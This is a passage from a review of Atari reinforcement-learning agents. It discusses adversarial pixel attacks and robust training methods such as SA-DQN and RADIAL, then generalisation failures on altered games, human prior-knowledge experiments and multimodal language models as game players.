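Suppose the network gives "up" the highest value on the original picture, but on the most damaging altered picture "up" is worth 0.6 and "down" 0.7. The difference is 0.1, so training adjusts the weights to reduce it. If "down" were worth 0.4, the difference would be −0.2. With c = 0.1, the penalty cannot go below −0.1, so it would no longer affect the weights. The penalty is called a hinge because it falls steadily as the difference falls, then stays constant.

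Like FGSM, the penalty treats the agent's preferred action as correct. Early in training that action is usually wrong, so the researchers left out the penalty for the first 1.5 million steps, raised ε gradually over the next 4 million, and held it at 1/255 for the last 500,000.

The hard part is finding the most damaging perturbation. One version of SA-DQN searches for it with PGD, which may miss it. The other uses convex relaxation, which replaces each unit's nonlinear activation with linear bounds and calculates an upper bound on how far any other action's value could rise above that of the agent's original choice. This upper bound may be too high but is never too low, so if it is below zero, no perturbation within ε can change that decision.

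SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation kept its full 21 points in Pong under PGD attacks of 10 and 50 steps. No perturbation within the allowed limit could have changed any of its decisions in the test games, so its score from those starting conditions is also guaranteed. In Road Runner it scored 44,732 under attack, although only 47.5% of its decisions had this guarantee. The version trained with PGD fell from 34,032 to 20,402 in that game and had no guaranteed decisions. Training with convex relaxation took about 50 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 15 for ordinary DQN.

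### RADIAL and the actions that matter

SA-DQN penalises any change of action equally, whether or not the change matters. Oikarinen and colleagues designed their method, RADIAL, to spend its effort where a mistake would be costly. It starts with a range for each Q-value. For a unit in the first layer with weights w, the output on any permitted picture lies within

(output on the real picture) ± ε × (sum of the absolute values of w)

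The second term is the most that FGSM could achieve against a linear function. A method called interval bound propagation then passes these ranges through each later layer to get an upper and a lower limit for every Q-value. The ranges are too wide because they allow every unit to reach its extreme at the same time, which usually no single picture could cause. But they are quick to calculate. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their agents in 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same machine.

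For an action a that the agent took and each alternative y, the added loss is

Qdiff × overlap

where

Qdiff = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))

overlap = max(0, upper limit of y − lower limit of a + ½ Qdiff)

If the upper limit for action y is far enough below the lower limit for action a, the overlap is zero, and no perturbation within ε can make y look better than a. Multiplying by Qdiff reduces the loss for alternatives almost as good as a.

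Suppose, with invented numbers, that "up" is worth 0.8 and its lower limit is 0.5. "Down" is worth 0 with an upper limit of 0.3, so its overlap is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2 and its loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. "Stay" is worth 0.75 with an upper limit of 1.05. Its overlap is larger, at 0.575, but its loss is only 0.05 × 0.575, or about 0.03, because taking it by mistake would lose very little reward. When the ball is far away in Pong and all the actions are worth nearly the same, the loss is close to zero. Training treats Qdiff as a fixed number, so the network cannot reduce the loss by making all its Q-values equal.

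For A3C, the method uses action probabilities instead of Qdiff and applies the ranges to the outputs from which the network calculates those probabilities.

### Scores under attack

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the methods on the four Atari games that Zhang and colleagues used. They trained every agent in the table against perturbations of ε = 1/255 only, and attacked every frame with ten steps of PGD. The last column gives their pessimistic score, calculated as if the agent takes the worst action its calculated ranges leave possible.

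| Game | Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 | Pessimistic score, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,197 |
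| Bank Heist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 1,345 |
| Bank Heist | RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 949 | 712 | 852 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 | 31,885 |

Both defences almost completely prevented the collapse that ordinary DQN suffers under the smallest of these attacks. They differ mainly against attacks larger than those they trained for, where SA-DQN lost Pong and most of its Road Runner score.

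In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN's score rose slightly under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues take such rises as a sign that untargeted PGD is a weak test, because it only tries to change the agent's action, and the new action may be better than the original. This rise is about the size of the statistical error, so it could also be due to chance. Their point still holds, though, because a stronger attack could lower scores further.

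*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested SA-DQN and both kinds of RADIAL agent against a different attack in Road Runner and Bank Heist, and found them much harder to attack than ordinary agents. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose which wrong action to push the agent towards, then searches for pixel changes that produce that action.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, argue that defences based on Zhang and colleagues' theory were not robust enough against stronger attacks, because researchers had no practical way to build an adversary that plans for the long term. Penalising changed actions also solves only part of the problem. An agent may do better to take a safer route, as in Schott and colleagues' narrow bridge example, and the penalty does not teach it to do so.

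Later methods try to account for the long-term effects of perturbations. ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an adversary, which takes twice as much experience and does not scale well to inputs as large as Atari screens. WocaR instead has the agent estimate a worst-case value for each action alongside the usual one. It needs no extra experience and works with DQN.

Zhang and colleagues obtained these scores in a simplified Atari set-up, training their networks for 6 million frames. The networks received one frame at a time instead of the usual stack of four, which gives an attacker a quarter as many pixel values to change.

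### Does robustness have to cost points?

Zhang and colleagues' three-state example suggests that an agent may have to choose between playing well and resisting attacks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this conflict almost disappears when the perturbations are small. The paper assumes that the best action in s is also the best action in every state of B(s). For example, a person who sees a Pong screen with each pixel altered by one brightness level would still know which way to move. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the best policy for the ordinary game is also the best policy against the strongest adversary.

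They support the assumption with attacks on trained agents and with a theorem that exceptions are rare when the true Q-values are mostly continuous and each state has a single best action. Atari games do not fit the last condition well. In Pong, for example, duplicate joystick actions create ties for the best action in every state. These ties are harmless, but they mean the theorem does not strictly apply.

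If the best ordinary policy is also the most robust one, DQN must be vulnerable because it falls short of that policy. Li and colleagues attribute this weakness to how DQN measures error. Training reduces the average Bellman error, which is the difference between a Q-value and its target, and this average can be small even if the network is badly wrong on a few inputs.

Li and colleagues prove that a network with a small average error can be vulnerable to attack in almost every state. For example, if all the states lie on a line from 0 to 1, the network might choose wrongly only in 100 intervals, each 0.00001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart. It would then be wrong in 0.1% of states and would almost always play well without an attacker. But an attacker who can move the agent's view by 0.01 could reach one of these intervals from any state. In the same kind of example, a small maximum error confines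 the vulnerable states to a narrow region.

Their agent, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on a stand-in for the largest Bellman error. Its theory also changes the target:

target = reward + γ × (lowest value of Q(s′, action preferred on seeing ŝ′), over all ŝ′ in B(s′))

The network picks its action from ŝ′, an altered picture of the next state s′, but the target uses the value of that action in the real state s′. Li and colleagues report that CAR-DQN ranked among the best methods both with and without attacks.

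*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), a later paper on the same method, repeated the comparison with earlier defences and included a second attack, MinBest, which lowers the agent's rating of its preferred action. In one Atari game, the PGD-trained version of SA-DQN scored 33,380 without an attack, 20,482 under PGD at ε = 1/255 and 0 at 3/255. Under MinBest, it scored 24,632 at 1/255 and 614 at 3/255. RADIAL-DQN scored 46,224 without an attack and 42,162 under PGD at 3/255, even though none of its decisions had a guarantee at that size. The lack of a guarantee is therefore weak evidence that an agent will fail.

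The proof that one policy can be best both with and without an attack does not mean that training will find it. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared standard training with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated robots. The table shows average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

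| Robot | Standard, no attack | Robust, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Robust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced ordinary return by 32% to 72%. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this loss to training getting stuck. Ordinary and robust training both make small changes to the weights and stop when no small change helps. The strongest adversary creates many more of these stopping points, often at policies that are robust but score poorly. Their remedy, BARPO, varies the adversary's strength during training to help the agent get past these points, and it consistently outperformed training against the full-strength adversary.

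The loss in score was much smaller in the four Atari games than in the robot tasks. SA-DQN scored about 7% less than ordinary DQN in Bank Heist and 12% less in Freeway, and RADIAL-DQN's largest loss was about 2%. The robots used a different family of algorithms, made continuous movements and received sensor readings instead of pixels, and any of these could explain the difference. The Atari result may also depend on the small ε used in training.

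### Changes that do not depend on the policy

All these defences protect against pictures within a set distance, ε, of the real one. Korkmaz (2023) studied directions of change in the Arcade Learning Environment that do not depend on the agent's policy. According to Li and colleagues, she found that even the agents of Zhang and colleagues and of Oikarinen and colleagues were susceptible to changes in these directions. An attacker using such a direction would need neither the network's weights nor a substitute for them.

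The finding is a serious objection to calling these agents robust without qualification. Neither method offers a guarantee against changes larger than its budget, and many changes that leave a game playable are far larger. Brightening the whole screen by 5% of the range from black to white changes each pixel by about 13 brightness levels, while the largest attack in the table above changed each by 5. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels at the edge of a white ball completely white. Oikarinen and colleagues recognised this gap and listed changes in contrast and brightness as future work.

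### Robust training on unfamiliar levels

Changes to the game, such as a moved paddle or a stopped car, are even further from what these methods train for. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their problem from the older one of robust decision processes, in which the adversary changes how the environment behaves but the agent sees it accurately. They consider the older framework more suitable for changes to the environment. Oikarinen and colleagues also state that their method does not address changing environment conditions.

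The SA-DQN and RADIAL scores above come from unaltered Atari games with perturbed pixels, and none of the six algorithms that Delfosse and colleagues ran on their game variations used robust training. Oikarinen and colleagues came closest to testing robustly trained agents on altered games. They used Procgen, a set of games whose levels a program generates. They trained PPO, with and without RADIAL, on 200 levels of each game and then tested the agents on the full range of levels.

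| Game | Agent | Training levels, no attack | Full range, no attack | Full range, ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | PPO | 30.2 | 26.1 | 8.5 |
| FruitBot | RADIAL-PPO | 28.0 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| CoinRun | PPO | 8.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| CoinRun | RADIAL-PPO | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jumper | PPO | 8.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Jumper | RADIAL-PPO | 6.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The protection against pixel attacks carried over to new levels, most clearly in FruitBot and CoinRun. But without an attack, robust training did not improve play on the new levels. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar levels narrowed only because the RADIAL agents scored lower on the familiar ones. By contrast, the ordinary regularisation that Farebrother and colleagues added to DQN improved its play on unfamiliar game modes.

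New levels are also milder than many of the Atari variations, since they keep the same rules and kinds of object. Robust training may help little on a variation such as LazyEnemy, where Pong's opponent stands still while the ball approaches. SA-DQN's penalty preserves the action the agent already prefers, and RADIAL's loss protects the actions that the agent's Q-values already favour. If an agent has learned to place its paddle by watching the opponent, both methods would train it to do so more consistently.

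## Do the failures show memorisation or missing concepts?

An agent can win nearly every point in Pong by watching the opponent to position its paddle, without having learned that it must hit the ball. Before researchers ran most of these tests, cognitive scientists had warned that a high Atari score does not rule this out. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguished learning which patterns go with high reward from building a model of what objects exist and what causes what, which a learner can use to predict and plan in new situations. They argued that DQN learns patterns, while people mostly build models.

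Their main example was Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. DQN trained for 924 hours of game time, compared with two hours of practice for DeepMind's human tester, and scored less than 10% as well as the tester. Later versions of DQN reached 83% and 96%, but the one that reached 83% was still close to random play after its first two hours of training. Two of the researchers watched an expert play for two minutes and beat the tester's average score after at most 20 minutes of practice. But this is a sample of only two people, and they had an advantage because they had already thought hard about the game.

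In addition to learning speed, Lake and colleagues discussed other goals that a Frostbite player could adopt at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or touching every ice floe exactly once. DQN cannot switch goals this way because each Q-value combines how the game works and what earns points in a single number. Even picking the action with the lowest Q-value would not minimise the score, since every Q-value assumes good play afterwards. A player with a model of the game can use the same model to pursue a new goal.

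They also predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would severely harm the performance of an agent that had not retrained. They reported no experiment on this, but later tests supported the prediction in many cases. In Boxing, for example, DQN lost its entire lead when the player was recoloured.

### From a failed test to a missing concept

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, similarly argued that the trained Breakout agent understands neither tunnels nor walls and has learned only "specific contingencies for particular scenarios". He was responding to a widely shared video's claim that the agent "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the bricks is the best technique. He cited A3C's failures when Kansky and colleagues moved the paddle or added a wall, and mentioned similar results from his own company on a slalom game, without giving figures. He compared the video's claim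 to overattribution in animal psychology, which means crediting an animal with more understanding than its behaviour requires.

The argument has three steps:

1. An agent that had the concept of a paddle would cope if the paddle sat a little higher.
2. The agent does not cope.
3. The agent therefore lacks the concept.

The evidence for step 2 was weak when Marcus wrote, because Kansky and colleagues had trained A3C only briefly. It is much stronger now that well-trained agents have failed on altered versions of Breakout, Pong and other games. Step 1 is harder to defend because, to play well, an agent also has to find the paddle in the picture and press the right button in time. A failure in either could look like a missing concept.

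An agent can score highly without the concept, so a high score alone does not show that the agent has it. This weaker conclusion does not depend on step 1.

*ToyBox* (2018), which introduced the editable Breakout that Atrey and colleagues later used, describes a direct test of the tunnel claim on a board where the tunnel is complete except for one brick. An agent that "knows" how to exploit a tunnel should aim at that brick. The median time before the brick disappeared ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on where the brick was. The agent's aim was therefore uneven, but a skilled player would also produce some spread because some bricks are harder to hit than others.

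*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes Breakout agents that, after long training, failed to launch a new ball when they lost one. They had learned early in training to press "fire" for this, but a skilled agent rarely loses the ball late in a game, so it had seldom met that situation. A person who knew what the button does would press it at any stage. According to the paper, the tunnel may be a strategy that takes planning many steps ahead, or the only intelligence may lie in the design of the training, which rewards delayed gains.

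### What training on one game can teach

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind replied to Lake and colleagues in a commentary, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. They agreed that humanlike intelligence depends on rich internal models and prior knowledge. Lake and colleagues took no position on whether a system should learn its models or receive them from its designers, but Botvinick and colleagues wanted agents to learn them with as little hand-engineering as possible, because nobody can write down detailed knowledge of every domain. They observed that designers who build knowledge into a system are passing on their own years of experience.

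Kansky and colleagues' Schema Network is open to the same objection, since people had labelled the objects for it.

Botvinick and colleagues also argued that a model's value lies in supporting useful behaviour, whether or not it describes the world accurately. Newton's mechanics is good enough for most everyday purposes but too crude for particle physics. An agent's models should therefore suit the range of tasks it is likely to face. By that standard, a policy that fits one version of Pong is not defective if Pong never changes. But they added that a good model should also work in unfamiliar conditions, and the 2015 DQN paper had set generalising to new situations as an aim.

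The most direct defence of the agents is that nobody rewarded them for generalising. Training looks for a policy with a high value of

J = average discounted reward in the training game

Suppose one policy follows the ball and another follows the opponent's paddle, and both choose the same action on every screen in training. They have the same J, so the reward does not favour either. Which one the agent learns depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the order of its experiences. In real Pong the two policies would differ slightly, because the opponent does not track the ball perfectly, but a small difference in reward may have little effect on what the network learns.

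This defence explains the failures but does not deny them, since the agent that follows the opponent still cannot play LazyEnemy, the Pong variation in which the opponent stands still. It does make the failures weaker evidence against the algorithm, which might learn the better policy from more varied games, as the improvement from training on several game versions suggests. The defence does not explain how people manage with so little variety within the game itself.

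### What people bring to a new game

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper argued that people and DQN "may be better seen as solving different tasks", because people already have years of related experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since a machine that learns like a person would need the same kind of starting knowledge.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the graphics but kept the layout, rules and shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version, told them the controls but not the goal, and let them play for up to 30 minutes.

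| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original drawings | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading drawings (for example, enemies as coins) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Real objects hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
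| All of this visual information hidden | 20 | 40 |

People took about eleven times as long when none of their visual knowledge applied. Many gave up on that version, and the researchers had to raise the pay, so the average may understate how hard it was. The most useful knowledge was very general. Knowing that distinct things on the screen are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike, helped players more than recognising a key or a ladder.

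Dubey and colleagues then trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller version of the game, since the full one was too hard for it. Its learning speed did not change significantly when they hid the identity of objects, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space. It needed about twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, perhaps because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, which builds in a preference for visual similarity. The researchers counted only runs in which the agent finished the game.

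This agent learned every version from scratch, so its steady performance does not contradict the collapse of trained Atari agents. Unlike those agents and people, it had no prior learning that a new drawing could contradict. Misleading drawings slowed people down more than plain blocks did, much as Gamrian and Goldberg's trained Breakout agents sometimes relearned an altered game more slowly than new agents learned it.

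Prior knowledge can also mislead people into something like a shortcut. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

People also slow down for reasons unrelated to concepts. When Dubey and colleagues reversed the arrow keys, players took nearly three minutes instead of 1.8, though they obviously still knew left from right. This counts against step 1 of the argument from failed tests, although the players recovered within minutes and a zero-shot test gives an agent no chance to recover.

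An earlier experiment, *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017), had people play one of four real Atari games that were new to them for at least 15 minutes. Players beat random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes, some had reached the professional tester's score in Frostbite, Venture and Stargunner, and were well on their way in Amidar. In all four games, they took only minutes to pass the score that a descendant of DQN had reached after 115 hours. The plots show each player's best score so far, which favours people in a comparison with an agent's average, but the difference in practice time is too large for this to matter much.

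Tsividis and colleagues also tried changing what new Frostbite players knew:

| Condition | Average score in first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Birds, fish and other creatures blurred | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched a skilled player first | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the instruction manual first | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Blurring had no significant effect, whereas Dubey and colleagues found that plain blocks more than doubled the playing time. These results may not conflict, because blurring left Frostbite's ice floes, water and igloo recognisable, and the role of its birds, which push the player around, is hard to guess even when they are clear. The platform game's key and door, by contrast, make the goal easy to guess. Nearly everyone in the original version reached the key before the door, compared with 42 of 120 people when both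 were blocks. The intervals in Frostbite are also wide enough to include a moderate effect. In both experiments, general ideas about objects mattered more than knowing what a particular object is.

Reading the manual raised the players' average score to about five times the normal level. They had not practised the right moves, so they must have worked out how to play from the description of the rules. DQN cannot use such a description, and its training includes nothing like one.

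All of this concerns how fast someone learns a game. The tests with moved paddles and frozen opponents measure how a player who already knows the game responds to a change. By then the agent has practised for hundreds of hours, far more than the people it is compared with, but it is at a disadvantage because all of that practice was on one game.

### Three accounts of the failures

An agent could fail a test for at least three reasons. It may have memorised an action sequence and be ignoring the screen. It may respond to the screen but rely on a shortcut, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. Or it may have sound concepts of the ball and paddle, but its perception may fail to find these objects when the picture changes. These explanations lead to different predictions, which the table compares with the results.

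| Test | Memorised action sequence | Shortcut cue | Sound concepts, fragile perception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly delayed actions | Collapse | Little change | Little change | DQN trained with delays hardly affected |
| Unfamiliar position in the same game | Collapse, unless the old moves still work | Depends on whether the cue still works | Little change | Amidar agent mostly stood still |
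| Paddle moved | Collapse | Depends on whether the cue still works | Little change if the agent still recognises the paddle | Briefly trained A3C scored poorly |
| Harmless shape added | No change | Collapse only if the shape disturbs the cue | Collapse possible, with recovery once the shape is gone | Breakout agent collapsed and recovered |
| Objects recoloured | No change | Collapse only if the cue changes | Collapse possible, unless the agent receives objects directly | Mixed for pixel agents, little change for object-based ones |
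| Cue removed, game made easier | Collapse if the game unfolds differently | Collapse | Little change | Most Pong agents collapsed |
| New rules | Collapse if the game unfolds differently | Depends on the rules | Loss until the agent learns the new rule | Partial transfer, varying by game |
| Invisible pixel changes | No change | Collapse if the change imitates or hides the cue | Collapse | DQN collapsed |

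The idea that agents memorise action sequences is the easiest to reject as a general explanation. An agent that ignored the screen would be unaffected by an added rectangle or an attack on its pixels, so the agents whose performance collapsed under those tests must have been using the picture. The explanation is true of some systems, such as the Brute, an algorithm that deliberately stores action sequences, and it may hold for agents in a few very predictable games.

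A looser kind of memorisation is harder to dismiss. An agent may have learned suitable responses to the screens it usually meets, but no reliable responses to other screens. This would explain the frozen Amidar agent better than a perceptual fault would, since every object on its screen looked normal.

Gamrian and Goldberg's experiment shows that the agent's skill was intact, since the agent played well again once an image translator had removed the rectangle from its input. This seems to favour fragile perception as the explanation, but the experiment does not show what kind of skill the agent had. Removing the rectangle would restore the performance of any policy that worked on ordinary screens, including one built on shortcuts or on responses to familiar screens.

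LazyEnemy separates the explanations better, because even the agent that received the ball's exact coordinates lost. Fragile perception cannot explain that loss, so a shortcut is very likely. In Boxing, a new colour ruined the pixel agent's performance but not that of the object-based agents, which suggests a perceptual fault. The failures seem to have different causes, and several could easily affect one agent at once.

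The results in the table come from different algorithms, games and amounts of training, and no single agent went through all the tests. Finding out what one DQN network had learned about Breakout would require delaying its actions, changing its starting position, recolouring and moving the game's objects, and then repeating the failed tests with the original appearance restored. Without such tests, the results are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming one.

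### Why pixel attacks are weak evidence about concepts

Marcus also cited the adversarial results of Huang and colleagues as a sign that what the agents learn is superficial. This inference is weaker than the one from altered games, because image classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial changes, yet they can do very well on new images of the kind they trained on. Lake and colleagues mention convolutional networks that misread only 0.2% of handwritten digits held back from training, which is close to human performance.

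An agent that loses Pong when pixels change by one brightness level has not necessarily memorised its training screens. A steep gradient and a narrow action gap are enough for the attack to succeed, whatever the network has learned about balls and paddles.

Someone who shares Marcus's view could answer that image classifiers lack concepts too. That may be true, but it needs evidence other than the attacks. If missing concepts caused the vulnerability, fixing it should also improve play in unfamiliar situations. Oikarinen and colleagues' robustly trained agents withstood pixel attacks on new levels, yet without attacks they played those levels no better than ordinary agents. These were Procgen games, not Atari, and the training may have removed the vulnerability without fixing its cause, but the result suggests that robustness to pixel changes and generalisation are separate problems.

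The two problems could still share a cause in some cases. Delfosse and colleagues note that researchers have documented shortcut learning in image classifiers as well as in reinforcement learning. A pattern too faint for people to see might predict reward in the training game, and an attack might work by imitating it. Huang and colleagues did not test whether this explains their attacks.

The invisible attacks show that the agents' choices depend on features of the picture that do not affect people's choices. This matters for safety and for comparing agents with people, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent has learned what a paddle is for.

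### "Not even close to human intelligence"

Delfosse and colleagues made the strongest claim of this kind in the title of their 2025 study of simplified games. A footnote on the first page narrows it considerably by defining intelligence as "the ability to adapt to structural simplifications in relational reasoning tasks", which are tasks where a player must pick out objects and work out how they relate to one another. The footnote adds that people adapt easily, while deep reinforcement-learning agents systematically fail.

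That addition makes the title true almost by definition, since agents cannot be close to having a capacity defined as one they fail to show. Without it, an experiment can test for the capacity, and the results support the more modest claim that most of the tested agents lost much of their score on changes that most people handled easily.

The judgement "not even close" also depends on the measure. People's scores held up far better than the agents' when the games changed, but a person can play Pong badly, do no worse after a change, and so adapt well without playing better than the agent.

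The study does not cover every kind of deep reinforcement-learning agent. All six pixel-based algorithms were model-free, meaning they learn what to do without learning to predict what the game will do next. Delfosse and colleagues did not test Dreamer, an agent that learns such a predictive model and plans with it, although they credit this type of agent with better extrapolation. Of the agents they mention, Dreamer is the closest to what Lake and colleagues recommended, so it would have been the most informative to test.

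Delfosse and colleagues infer from the score drops on easier games that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. But a drop can have other causes. The agent may get stuck, as in Freeway, or pursue a different goal from the human one, as the researchers say it does in Kangaroo. They removed the suspected cue itself only in Pong, so in the other games a lower score does not identify a misleading cue.

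They conclude that learning from reward will not produce real understanding unless the agents also have suitable built-in assumptions and researchers test them properly. Each of their agents received reward from only one fixed game, so the evidence supports a narrower claim about training on a single fixed game. Taiga and colleagues trained agents on several versions of a game, and those agents also learned from reward but generalised better.

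Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their variations have no common scale of difficulty, so a 50% drop on one may not mean the same as a 50% drop on another, and that future agents may overfit to the published variations. They believe that an agent which trained only on the original game and then solved enough variations would probably have learned the intended task. This treats passing Marcus's test as evidence of learning, which is a more demanding standard than anything the 2015 scores measured.

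### Language models as Atari players

Unlike DQN, multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can describe a paddle or a ladder in words before they have played a game. In *AtariBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks over 20 Atari games among a group that included Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 5.1. PPO agents trained on the individual games still came first in 14 of the 16 games for which trained agents were available. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly named the goal in Montezuma's Revenge, to fetch a key, but consistently failed to carry it out. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a snake game and a puzzle about rotated objects, then tested it on the seven games of *Atari-GPT* (2024), an earlier benchmark. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, mostly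 because of Ms. Pac-Man, but it scored 0 in Breakout and −26 in Pong. A game score alone therefore can't show whether an agent has the relevant concepts, since GPT-4o could name the goal and still fail to reach it. No one appears to have published a test of a language model on altered Atari games, such as LazyEnemy or Freeway with stopped cars. Such a test would help to separate missing concepts from poor control, because researchers could ask the model what had changed on the screen as well as score its play.
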